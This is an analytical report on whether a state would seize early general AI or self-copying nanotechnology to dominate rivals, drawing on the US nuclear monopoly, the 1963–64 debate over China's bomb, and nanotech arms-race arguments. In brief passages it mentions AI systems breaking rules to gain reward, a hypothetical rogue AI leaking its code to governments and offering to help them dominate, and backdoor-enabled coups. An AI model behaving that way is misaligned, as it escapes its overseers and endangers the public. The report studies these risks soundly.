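# The risk that a powerful state seizes early general AI or nanotechnology to dominate others

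## The question and the terms it needs

Writers on artificial intelligence and nanotechnology have worried for decades that a powerful state might get hold of a very capable new technology before its rivals and use it to dominate the rest of the world. The worry centres on the period when AI is already powerful but people still own and direct it. How tempted a leading state would be depends partly on the technical question of what it could do with the technology and partly on the political question of what it would want to do. A state may have the ability to dominate others without the desire, since a government may hold a weapon for years and never find a use for it that justifies the consequences.

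Suppose a company in a large country has trained a system that can do most expert work, including writing software, designing experiments, planning supply lines and finding weaknesses in other people's computer networks. The company can run many thousands of copies at once. The defence ministry learns of the system some weeks after the engineers do. Its analysts estimate that the nearest foreign laboratory is about nine months behind, though they admit this is little better than a guess. Officials there don't expect the lead to last, and one of them asks what the country could do in those nine months.

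Fear could lead even a government without malicious aims to consider using early general AI or nanotechnology to dominate others, if it believes that its rivals would consider the same in its place.

### Terms

Early general AI means AI near human ability across most intellectual work, which people can still own and direct. Older texts call it "nascent" or "near-human" AI. Recent papers define the threshold slightly differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reserves "artificial general intelligence" for systems that perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and notes that a few people think such systems already exist. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "powerful AI" for AI that outperforms humans across most or all cognitive tasks, a term that also covers much of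 what comes later. The boundary is blurred, and a government could well cross it without agreeing that it had.

Superhuman AI is AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Older texts call it "transhuman AI" and newer ones "superintelligence". *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) describes superintelligence as general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive capacities and can bring about revolutionary advances across a very wide range of sectors.

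The transition period is the time between the first early general AI and the first superhuman AI. Its length strongly affects the risk of a state seizing early AI, but nobody knows how long it would be. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom thought the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might be quick, because reaching human level looked much harder. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2002) found that people who expected a rapid transition guessed it would take anywhere from minutes to years. At the short end of that range, the risk of seizure mostly disappears, because a state needs time to learn that a system exists, decide what to do with it, and act.

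In this report, "nanotechnology" means molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products atom by atom with machines that can also copy themselves. It does not cover sunscreens or computer chips, as the broader sense of the word does. The report treats general AI and nanotechnology together partly because each might lead to the other. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension* (2004), Goertzel expected molecular manufacturing to yield extremely powerful hardware for AI, and AI to speed up molecular manufacturing.

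Seizure means a state taking control of a technology that others developed, whether by law, pressure, ownership, force or theft. Examples include a nationalisation act, armed guards at a data centre, and a foreign intelligence service copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system).

A decisive strategic advantage, a phrase from Bostrom, is a lead in capability large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Patell and Guest adopt a stricter definition, which also requires that the holder be able to sustain its position indefinitely. A state that held such a lead for half a year, did nothing with it and then lost it would have had a decisive strategic advantage under the first definition but not the second. The first suits the present question better because the pressure to act comes largely from the belief that the lead will run out.

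### The argument in premises

Most versions of the worry share a common skeleton, although few authors set it out in full:

1. Early general AI, or molecular manufacturing, gives its holder a large advantage over those who lack it.
2. The advantage is temporary, because rivals will build or steal the same thing.
3. During the transition period the technology does what its holder orders.
4. The holder is a state with rivals, or a firm that such a state can bring under its control.
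5. Therefore the state's incentive to use the technology against its rivals peaks before superhuman AI exists.

The conclusion does not quite follow. Premises 1 and 2 show that a state should act before its lead closes, but the lead could grow for a while first, and the best moment to act might then come after superhuman AI had arrived. In that case, a government would do better to wait unless it feared that a rival would reach superhuman AI first or that a superhuman system would not take orders. If the system would not take orders, the transition period would be the last time the government could rely on AI as an instrument.

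The conclusion also covers only when the incentive is highest, and the incentive could be weak even then. For some years the United States was the only nuclear power, and it did not use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union, a hostile rival that was developing its own bomb.

Critics reject different premises, and much of the apparent disagreement about "AI dominance" is over which premise fails. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into dominance, extinction and replacement doctrines, which correspond fairly well to the premises.

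Adherents of the replacement doctrine deny premise 1 because they expect AI to take over much human work without producing military technology that lets one actor prevail over all the others. Someone who grants that AI will be very capable can also deny premise 1 by appealing to nuclear deterrence. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that a decisive military advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly. They add that a technology that spread gradually through economies, as those of the Industrial Revolution did, would not necessarily give the leader such an advantage. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superhuman AI.

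Premise 2 faces two opposing objections. According to the dominance doctrine, AI systems will at some point do most AI research, after which the leader's progress will compound and its lead will be permanent. Other analysts hold that espionage would make any lead too brief to matter. Both views weaken the case for haste, because a state has little reason to hurry if it is certain its lead will grow or if its secrets leak within weeks. But the rivals of a state with a growing lead can't safely wait, and if they consider a preventive attack (an attack made now because the other side will be too strong later), the leader has a reason to move early after all.

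Adherents of the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control of superhuman AI. This does not contradict premise 3, which covers only the period before superhuman AI, but it weakens the premise if that period is very short or if early systems already disobey. Rendall and colleagues point to present-day systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. In 2002, Goertzel could still write that when someone used an AI program to do something immoral, the human who had set it up was at fault. Premise 3 extends that view to machines of roughly human ability, perhaps wrongly.

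One objection to premise 4, the remaining premise, is that companies rather than governments are building the most capable systems in the United States. Patell and Guest give three replies. The government can buy strategic capabilities from independent firms, it may become more closely entangled with them later, and foreign governments may believe the ties are close whether or not they are. They note that Chinese military researchers saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. Another objection accepts that the state holds the technology but denies that it would want to dominate anyone, a question that technical arguments can't settle.

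### Three ways to get the technology

A state can take the technology from a domestic firm, steal it from abroad, or build it in its own project. Each route affects the state's lead over other states differently.

A state that takes a system from a domestic firm quickly gains whatever lead the firm had. It needs legal powers, money or some means of pressure, and it needs the engineers to stay. There may be no clear moment of seizure, because a state can gain control without anyone announcing it, through a contract, then a security rule, then an official with a veto over releases.

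Theft works differently because the victim keeps the original. A thief that started behind can at best catch up, unless it also sabotages the victim or develops its copy faster. Theft therefore matters mostly because it can shorten someone else's lead. It can also be dangerous because the thief may be willing to use the technology against others when the original holder never would have.

A state project to develop the technology raises the same risk as seizing it from another developer, although it is not seizure in the strict sense. It takes longer to set up than a seizure, and rivals who learn of it have little reason to think its purpose is commercial. It also leaves no separate private firm that might refuse to cooperate.

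### Misuse and loss of control

In the scenario above, the AI obeys its owners, and the danger comes from what they tell it to do. A different danger is that an AI escapes human control and pursues goals nobody gave it. Bostrom and colleagues allow for both when they write that a decisive strategic advantage could fall to the first superintelligent AI or to whoever controls it. The distinction matters because reducing one danger can increase the other. Research that makes AI more obedient lowers the chance of escape, but it also gives a government that wants to dominate others a more reliable tool.

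Haste connects the risk that a state uses AI to dominate others with the risk that people lose control of the AI. Bostrom and colleagues argue that developers in a race invest less in safety research, tolerate fewer delays for installing and testing control methods, and drop methods that use computing power or reduce performance. A government that wants to exploit a nine-month lead has strong reason to make the same cuts. Rendall and colleagues accordingly count loss of control among the dangers of rivalry between states, along with war and the chance that the other side wins. They also cite a scenario from Lukas Gloor that combines these risks, in which a rogue AI sends its source code to foreign governments with little to lose and promises to help them towards world domination.

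Fear of losing control of AI can restrain states, but it can also give them a motive to dominate others. In the game-theoretic model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), the key variable is how bad states consider losing control to be. If they consider it bad enough, a mutual moratorium on superhuman AI can serve their own interest. But a government convinced that someone will build an uncontrollable machine may conclude that it must police everyone else's laboratories. Bostrom and colleagues mention, as one option, development paths that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage with which to stabilise the world in an emergency. Goertzel's 2004 version was a "steward", an AI somewhat smarter than people that would watch the world and stop dangerous research. He acknowledged that its most likely builder was "some particular power bloc" pursuing its own interests.

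### What the strength of the temptation depends on

"How strong is the temptation?" is too broad to answer, so it helps to break it into five quantities: how large the advantage is, how long it lasts, how much the state would lose by using it, how much it fears losing by waiting, and how strong the checks inside the state are.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage: "subnuclear dominance", with which a state could subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, and a "strategic monopoly", which would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the state's mercy. A state with subnuclear dominance could win trade disputes, cyber campaigns and perhaps regional wars, but it could not safely give orders to another nuclear power.

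How long the advantage lasts depends on how quickly rivals catch up, on espionage and on the length of the transition period. Whether it lasts long enough depends on how much time the state needs to exploit it. Nine months may be ample for a cyber campaign but far too short to build and deploy an AI-designed missile defence.

A state that uses its advantage may lose trade and allies, but against a nuclear power, retaliation is by far the greatest harm it risks. Patell and Guest set the threshold at the point where the expected harm from a retaliatory attack falls below an unacceptably disastrous level, which requires a set of demanding technical conditions to hold. The technology itself may reduce this expected harm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that AI-based intelligence work could make it much easier to find warheads, intercontinental missiles and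 nuclear submarines. A capability of this kind that only partly works might be worse than one that fails outright, because a government could mistakenly trust it.

The feared cost of waiting is what a government thinks will happen to it if it holds back and a rival develops the technology first. Patell and Guest observe that national security officials may come to worry about the threat of a decisive strategic advantage even while it remains deeply uncertain whether one is technically possible. The two sides cannot easily correct each other's estimates, since AI, as Rendall and colleagues remark, is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Ignorance can also reduce the fear, and Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superhuman AI as science fiction for as long as they have no experience of it.

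The checks inside the state are the legislature, the courts, the officers who might refuse an order, the company staff who might resign, and the voters. An account using only the other four quantities would treat the state as a single decision-maker, which no state is. These checks may change as the technology advances. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that automated security and surveillance could let a regime sustain itself without support from wider elites or the public. Amadori and colleagues raise the possibility of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superhuman system, perhaps through a back door planted by one engineer, subverts the existing political and military authorities. Patell and Guest describe what they call type shift, in which the people in charge may change or change their minds, and a government that sincerely wants no empire today may want one once it comes within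 reach. If that is right, the checks weaken as the advantage grows, and one cannot estimate the two separately.

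## The American nuclear monopoly and the decision not to use it, 1945–1964

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its leaders knew the monopoly would end, they regarded the Soviet Union as hostile, and they had already dropped two bombs on Japanese cities. If a temporary lead in a powerful technology strongly tempts a state to dominate its rivals, there should be evidence of that temptation in this period. American officials discussed using the monopoly more seriously than their public statements suggested, but the government decided against it. The implications for other technologies depend on why it did so.

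### A monopoly made by law

The US Army had run the wartime bomb project, with firms such as DuPont building and operating plants under contract, so little of the field was in private hands by 1945. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 made the state's control permanent. It gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and of nearly all the plants that produced it. It also barred private patents on atomic weapons and created a category of information, "restricted data", which covered the making of weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power. On the usual reading, such information was restricted from the moment it existed, whoever produced it, so a physicist with no government job could break the law by publishing his own calculations. The maximum penalty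 for disclosing it with intent to injure the United States was death.

The Act also shut out Britain by forbidding exchanges with any foreign country until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1943 to pool their atomic work and in 1944 to continue after the war, and British scientists had helped design the bomb at the Los Alamos laboratory. The British government decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb and tested one in 1952. The secrecy rules came too late to keep the design of the plutonium bomb from the Soviet Union, because Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, had passed it to Soviet intelligence in 1945. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy. As late as the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the most probable date for that bomb was mid-1953. Some of the American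 patience may have come from this mistake, because a government that overestimates its lead feels less pressure to use it.

The United States offered to give up its monopoly. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from the uranium mines onwards. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban and destroy atomic weapons and settle the controls afterwards, with the veto intact.

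The disagreement over sequence was hard to resolve. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and give up its own programme while the Americans still held bombs, whereas Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm with no assurance that anyone else had. The UN's atomic commission approved the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and may never have intended to accept any plan that would stop it.

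By 1950 American officials no longer much wanted the bargain themselves. *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council review of strategy written after the Soviet test, warned that an agreement on atomic energy alone would disarm the United States more than the Soviet Union, which could then attack Western Europe with conventional forces. It also argued that effective control would require opening up Soviet society so much that the Soviet system itself would have to change.

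### The case for using it

The best-known civilian advocate of exploiting the monopoly was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament. In *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946), he argued that if several independent states held atomic weapons, they would sooner or later fight a war that destroyed civilisation, and that only an international government with sole control of the weapons could prevent this. He thought the Soviet Union would probably not join one freely, but that for a few years the United States could press it to. Russell therefore wanted the Americans and their allies to form a confederation, invite the Soviet Union to join and, if it refused, apply pressure even at the risk of war, though he expected it to give way.

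Russell went further two years later, in a May 1948 letter to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent. He predicted that war would bring a Soviet invasion of Western Europe from which its civilisation might not recover for centuries, but he still thought the war worth fighting. He supported threatening atomic war because he feared what the world would become if nobody used the monopoly while it lasted, not because he valued American supremacy for its own sake. But his argument requires a believable threat, so it depends on whether the United States could have won the war it threatened.

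Within the American government, the argument for striking first grew out of air strategy. There was no complete defence against bombers, so officers reasoned that the way to stop an atomic attack was to destroy the enemy's bombers and factories beforehand. Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, traces this reasoning through reports, lectures and war plans. General Orvil Anderson, who wrote most of a postwar report on the bombing of Japan, held that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force intended for America's eventual destruction. By that definition, bombing a rival's laboratory can count as self-defence.

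The idea of striking first reached President Truman. A board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini Atoll advised that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence and that Americans should revise their traditional view of what counts as aggression. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, bracketed the paragraphs containing this advice for Truman's careful consideration. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, explained in a covering letter that the paragraphs concerned legislation that would require the president, after consulting the Cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack.

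Gentile concludes that military planners were thinking about winning a war rather than deterring one, and that preventive war fitted easily with this outlook. The evidence that they wanted to start one is weaker. A plan for heavy bombing in the first days of a war does not commit anyone to choosing war, and Forrestal's letter could refer to stopping an attack already in preparation rather than attacking a rival because it is growing stronger. A few officials did publicly advocate preventive war in 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested its bomb. When Anderson recommended it to an interviewer, the Air Force chief of staff removed him as head of the Air War College. That August, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, told a Boston audience that the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace", and the State Department promptly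 disowned the speech.

### Why the government declined

NSC 68, a National Security Council paper drafted by a group under Paul Nitze of the State Department, considers preventive war as one of four courses open to the United States. Supporters of preventive war held that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world in every way it found expedient, and some added that democracies could mobilise their strength only in the crisis of war. NSC 68 calls this second argument powerful in the light of history, but rejects preventive war on military, moral and political grounds.

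The military objection was that an atomic attack would hurt the Soviet Union badly without making it surrender. Soviet forces could still overrun most or all of Eurasia, and the long war that followed would destroy the free societies of Western Europe that the United States meant to protect.

For most of the American monopoly, the nuclear arsenal was tiny and would have been slow to use. Figures that the US government later declassified put the stockpile at two bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Some older compilations count differently and give higher numbers, such as 235 for 1949. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983) that the bombs of 1947 were stored unassembled, that 39 men needed more than two days to put one together, and that through 1948 only about 30 bombers could carry them. Truman did not receive a formal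 account of the stockpile until April 1947.

In 1949 the Joint Chiefs received the Harmon Report, an official estimate of what a much larger attack would achieve. As Gentile recounts it, the report estimated that atomic strikes on seventy Soviet cities would reduce Soviet industry by 30 to 40 percent. It judged that the bombing was unlikely to break the population's will and might instead confirm Soviet propaganda, unite the people and make them readier to fight. The one advantage it identified was speed, since nothing else could do so much damage so quickly. The United States was therefore unlikely to have won a war in 1946 or 1947 without years of fighting. The Soviet leadership seems to have acted on a similar estimate, since it blockaded West Berlin from June 1948 to May 1949, when it had no atomic weapon.

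NSC 68 also gives moral and political reasons against a surprise attack. Such an attack would be repugnant to many Americans, and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Many people, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it difficult to build a satisfactory international order afterwards. Elsewhere, the paper considers a successful surprise attack launched later, after years of American isolation, and describes the task of restoring order after it as appalling and unlikely to succeed. NSC 68 calls such considerations "no less weighty because they are imponderable". It makes an exception only if a Soviet blow is on its way or about to be delivered, in which case the United States should strike first if it can.

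The drafters remarked only once on Russell's preferred method, a threat without a war, and took it as a fact that the United States was not then prepared to use its atomic superiority to coerce the Soviet Union into agreements. They wanted that superiority to protect the United States and its allies while they rearmed. They were less worried about a planned Soviet attack than one might expect. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, he thought in early 1950 that the Soviet leaders were taking greater risks because they believed American power was fading, and that the danger was war through miscalculation.

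Because NSC 68 also expected a preventive war to go badly, it doesn't show how much its moral objections would have mattered on their own. The following years come closer to a test. The United States rearmed quickly after the Korean War began in June 1950, and by 1953 it had more than a thousand nuclear weapons, while the Soviet force was far smaller and had little ability to reach American cities. If weakness alone had held the United States back, its interest in preventive war should have grown with its arsenal.

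Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), showed that senior officials worried constantly about the shifting nuclear balance and were more sympathetic to preventive war than historians had supposed. He argued that American caution in 1950 and 1951 owed a good deal to a sense of weakness, and that the government became more willing to risk escalation as its forces grew. In September 1953, Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that, if the arms race became unbearable, the country might have to ask whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the most favourable moment. In 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on an early war. Eisenhower turned the idea down, and late that year he approved a national policy statement that ruled out preventive war.

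These years are stronger evidence of political restraint than the monopoly itself, because the military reasons for holding back had become much weaker, though Soviet forces could still devastate Western Europe and the Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear device in August 1953. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman was reading a later doctrine of deterrence back into the 1940s. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) claims more broadly that no American president facing the actual prospect of nuclear war has believed dominance to be "achievable — or safe". This combines two reasons for restraint that have different implications, since a president who thinks dominance is impossible may change his mind when the technology improves.

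### China, 1963–1964

These reasons are easier to separate in the American debate over China's nuclear programme, because the imbalance of power was so large. By 1963 the United States had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and China had none, and American officials discussed whether to use force to keep it that way. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and then Johnson, later dismissed the discussions as talk rather than serious planning. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified records to show that the discussions went well beyond talk.

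Kennedy saw a nuclear-armed China as intolerable. In January 1963 Bundy told the director of the CIA that the president wanted the country to be ready to act unless the Chinese gave up their programme. One adviser recalled Kennedy thinking aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to take out the Chinese facilities. In April the Joint Chiefs listed possible measures, including sabotage by Nationalist Chinese forces from Taiwan, a naval blockade, conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear strike. But General Curtis LeMay, as acting chairman, called overt force unrealistic. He warned that Beijing might not keep to a test ban signed under pressure, and that unilateral action carried a strong risk of retaliation and escalation. He thought Soviet cooperation could make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender on the issue.

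Kennedy therefore sent Averell Harriman to sound out Khrushchev in July 1963. Khrushchev declined to discuss it and said a nuclear China would become more restrained. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, but asked whether planes carrying 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, in northern China, would be shot down. By December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it required so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same targets.

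An analysis of how much a Chinese bomb would matter did the most to weaken the case for attacking China's nuclear program. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's planning staff, concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not alter the military balance in Asia for the foreseeable future. China's leaders would have strong reasons for caution, because American weapons could reach their country and they could not strike back at the United States. In April 1964 Johnson examined the methods of attack. He found that the United States might not have identified all the targets, that a successful attack would delay the program by perhaps four or five years, and that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. An unprovoked attack would also damage America's standing in world opinion. He considered a covert operation the most politically feasible option, as long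 as the United States could deny involvement, but he preferred to hold it in reserve in case of open Chinese aggression.

Not everyone agreed with Robert Johnson. Bundy thought a summary of his work "defused the issue too much". *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) describes an October 1964 report from a Pentagon office that assumed rapid growth in the Chinese arsenal and warned that by 1980 any serious conflict with China could mean 100 million American deaths. President Johnson had already accepted his advisers' recommendation, on 15 September 1964, to let the Chinese test go ahead rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", though they left room for an attack if fighting broke out for other reasons. The advisers also proposed approaching Moscow once more, but the Soviet ambassador treated a Chinese bomb as a fact to be accepted.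 A presidential election was weeks away, and the President was running as the candidate of peace.

China tested its bomb on 16 October, and the debris showed that it used enriched uranium. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and had mistaken a facility at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. The uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou, which they had judged to be behind schedule. A raid on Baotou alone, the kind of operation that Kennedy and Chiang had discussed, would have left Lanzhou working.

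*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) statistically compares the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which one state attacked another's nuclear facilities, or seriously considered doing so, with pairs of countries in which neither happened. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the other country before, if its government was highly autocratic, and if the two countries' foreign policy interests diverged. The attacks are few, and several were made during wars already under way, including the Allied raids on the heavy-water plant in occupied Norway and the American bombing of Iraq in 1991. The best-known attack outside such a war is Israel's 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Historians can also learn that a state seriously considered an attack only where governments have opened their records or officials have talked.

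All three conditions held between the United States and China in 1963. They fit Kennedy's interest in a strike well, but they do not explain why the United States never attacked. The main reasons in Burr and Richelson's account were doubt that an attack would work and a growing belief that the United States could live with a Chinese bomb.

### What the restraint is evidence of

No episode between 1945 and 1964 offered an American president a large gain at low risk. In 1946 the potential gain was large, but the bomb could not have secured it. In 1964 the United States could have destroyed the Chinese sites it knew of, but its own analysts thought there was little to gain. The years around 1953 came nearest, and a president did then wonder whether to start a war. The record is therefore evidence against the view that a lead by itself drives a state to attack. It is much weaker evidence about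 what a government would do if it believed it could disarm a rival at low risk. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, cautions more generally that good historians embrace "uncertainty, context, and the nongeneralizable", which disappoints policymakers looking for lessons. The evidence also comes from only one democracy, under three or four presidents.

Patell and Guest describe a related difficulty, which they call the power shift problem. How a state behaves while rivals and allies constrain it may be a poor guide to how it will behave once a new technology removes most of those constraints. They also point out that during the Cold War the United States at times shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war. This is evidence of restraint, though by then the Soviet Union could retaliate.

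Early general AI might change some of the conditions that kept the United States from acting. Atomic weapons were scarce because plutonium came slowly from a few reactors, whereas a trained AI system can run in as many copies as the available computers allow. Those copies would help most with operations carried out through software, since aircraft and missiles would still need factories. AI might also reduce the ignorance about targets that made a strike on China so uncertain, and automated surveillance might make a defeated country easier to govern than NSC 68 predicted.

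The enemy's ability to retaliate, however, is a stronger reason for restraint today than it was in 1946. The Soviet army could threaten Western Europe then, but the Soviet Union could not destroy American cities. Russia and China can destroy them today, and would still be able to unless AI also defeated their nuclear forces.

Public unwillingness may be the condition most open to change. NSC 68 describes repugnance at a surprise atomic attack, which would have killed enormous numbers of people and which nobody could have hidden. A campaign that disabled a rival's laboratories through their computer networks might kill no one, and the government responsible could deny it. In 1963 American officials were already looking for an attack they could disown, such as Kennedy's anonymous airplane or the commando raid he discussed with Chiang, but they had none that they trusted to work.

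## Nanotechnology as the prize, 1986–2008

The American nuclear monopoly was hard to exploit partly because the United States built bombs so slowly. In the 1980s a few writers began to worry that molecular manufacturing would remove this obstacle. If it works, it would let a factory build another factory, so a state with a small head start could have an enormous arsenal before its rivals had begun building theirs. No one has built such a factory, and some chemists think no one can. But the people in this debate worked out many of the arguments that others later made about AI.

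### Drexler and the leading force

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler brought the idea to a wide public with *Engines of Creation* (1986). His central proposal was the assembler, a molecular machine that would hold reactive molecules in position so that they bond exactly where a designer wants them. An assembler able to build almost anything could also build copies of itself, and if each copy did the same, there might be tonnes of them within days.

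Drexler feared governments as well as "grey goo", the escaped self-copying machines that might reduce the living world to dust, for which readers mostly remember the book. A state with the first assemblers could almost immediately copy its existing weapons in vast numbers and far better materials, because its engineers could finish the designs before the first assembler worked. It could also release programmable "germs", microscopic weapons under computer control. Drexler concluded that such a state could build a decisive military force with unprecedented speed. It might also have little need for its own people, since machines could replace both workers and soldiers.

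Drexler considered several ways of preventing this and rejected most of them. A worldwide ban would fail because inspectors could not find microscopic replicators or AI software. One power could enforce a ban only by conquering and occupying hostile states that had nuclear weapons, and afterwards nobody could trust the conqueror to stop its own research. A secret crash programme by the democracies would involve too many people for too many years to stay hidden from the Soviet Union, whose leaders might attack while they still could. He also distrusted a balance of technology. In the past a country could lag by several years and stay roughly level in military strength, but with fast replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal". Even if the two sides were exactly equal, each would have a reason to strike first.

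Drexler therefore wanted a group of cooperating democracies to take and keep the lead. The lead had to be comfortable, because people who think they may lose a race tend to panic. The group would do its first assembler work in sealed laboratories, keep the details secret, and use the time to develop "active shields", automatic defences that protect without threatening anyone. His example was a space-based system that fires only at massed missile launches, cannot tell one side's missiles from the other's, and takes no daily orders from generals. The democracies would let other countries inspect the key designs, invite the Soviet Union to take part, and avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory.

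Under the plan, a group of states would hold a decisive strategic advantage and use it only for defence. Drexler thought this realistic because democratic governments could already blast continents, and people accepted that because those governments were "fairly tame and stable". The American record after 1945 gives him some support, though less than it seems to, since the United States had doubted that it could win a war. The Soviet Union would also have to see the plan as harmless. A shield that stopped every massed launch would remove its ability to retaliate as well as to attack, and Soviet inspectors would have to confirm that the builders had not secretly exempted their own missiles.

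### What a ten-day lead would be worth

Mike Treder, in *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005), assumed that portable manufacturing appliances could make their own weight in products every day. If a country started with one tonne of these machines and used all their output to make more machines, its stock would double daily and reach 1,024 tonnes after ten days. If a rival then started with one tonne of identical machines, the first country would have about a thousand times as much, and that ratio would hold for as long as both stocks kept doubling daily.

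More generally, a country with a lead of length L has 2^(L/T) times its rival's stock, where T is the doubling time. With a doubling time of fifteen minutes, a lead of two and a half hours gives the same ratio as ten days in the example. A country one day behind still has half its rival's stock if stocks double daily, so Drexler's remark about a fatal day depends on machines that copy themselves within hours.

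The doubling cannot go on for long. By the thirtieth day the leader would have about a billion tonnes of machines, more than half the weight of the steel the world makes in a year. Well before then, the machines would probably run short of usable materials or energy. When the leader reaches its limit, the rival is still doubling, and if the two have similar resources, the rival catches up ten days later. So a ten-day lead gives the leader great but temporary superiority, unless it uses that time to stop the rival. If their resources differ, the country with more territory and energy may end up ahead even if it started second.

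Designing and testing weapons also take time, and extra factories do little to shorten it, since they can quickly make more copies of a missile but can't fix a bad design. Vandermolen (2006), in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, expected design to be the hardest and most expensive part of production, as it is with software. Cheap prototypes would help, since engineers could build and test a new version every day. But they could not test it against an enemy's actual defences until the war began, and a government would take a serious risk by using a weapon for the first time in an attack on a nuclear power. A thousandfold lead in machines might therefore give a much smaller lead in fighting strength.

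### Gubrud's argument

In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, worked out in more detail how states would behave. He noted that no race had begun. Laboratories in many countries were doing related work in chemistry and electronics, but none was close to an assembler, and sceptical governments would pay only for research with quick returns. He expected a race to begin once molecular manufacturing seemed achievable with perhaps five years of effort. The United States, Japan and Europe would lead it, and Russia, China, India and Israel would join.

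He then argues that the earlier a country tries to finish, the more steeply the cost rises, so even a very expensive American programme would give the United States a lead of only a few years over its closest rivals. A country that can't afford a crash programme need only wait a little for the price to fall, and it may finish not far behind the leader.

A country that won the race would have at most a few years to decide whether to "impose a world order that prevents the rise of a competitor" or accept that it would soon face a rival with the same technology.

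Gubrud thought that rivalry between near-equals would then be extremely unstable, for two reasons that correspond to ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is stable if a country gains nothing by building faster, because its rival will match it. With self-copying machines, each generation a country missed would halve its force relative to its rival's, and an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful first strike. He estimated that mature replicators might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes and that a full build-up of weapons might take a day. A government that heard rumours of a rival's build-up would have little time to check them before starting its own.

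A crisis is stable if neither side gains by striking first. Gubrud expected this stability to fail in the oceans and in orbit, where swarms of small machines from both sides would mix. A side that attacked everywhere at once could destroy many enemy machines before a warning reached them, because no signal travels faster than light. Adding more machines would bring the enemies closer together and increase the advantage of surprise. Swarms of sensors would also make it impossible to hide missile submarines, which are an important part of a second-strike force, the nuclear weapons that can survive a first attack and retaliate.

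Small differences between rivals would make matters worse. A country with slower replicators might start building in secret, and once its rival found out, the secret builder would feel pressure to use its early lead before losing it. An established power that saw a challenger catching up might attack first.

Yet Gubrud doubted that any state would gain a decisive lead. He thought nuclear weapons would remain a strong deterrent until molecular machines were very refined, partly because early ones would be sensitive to radiation. A country that was behind could also enlarge its arsenal, hide it better and build new missiles to get through the leader's defences. He questioned whether politicians would dare to attack a large nuclear force. Even if the rival had lost its nuclear weapons, leaders of a democracy would probably be unwilling to start an unprovoked war against a large country. The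 possible victims would also be hurrying to catch up, so he expected several states to acquire the technology at about the same time.

These doubts are somewhat at odds with his figures. If a full build-up takes a day, a lead of even one year is far more than a state needs. His scepticism makes sense only if the early machines are so slow and fragile that turning a laboratory success into reliable weapons takes up most of the lead. He did expect early systems to need special materials and controlled surroundings such as vats of fluid. The length of that stage is therefore crucial, and he had no way of estimating it.

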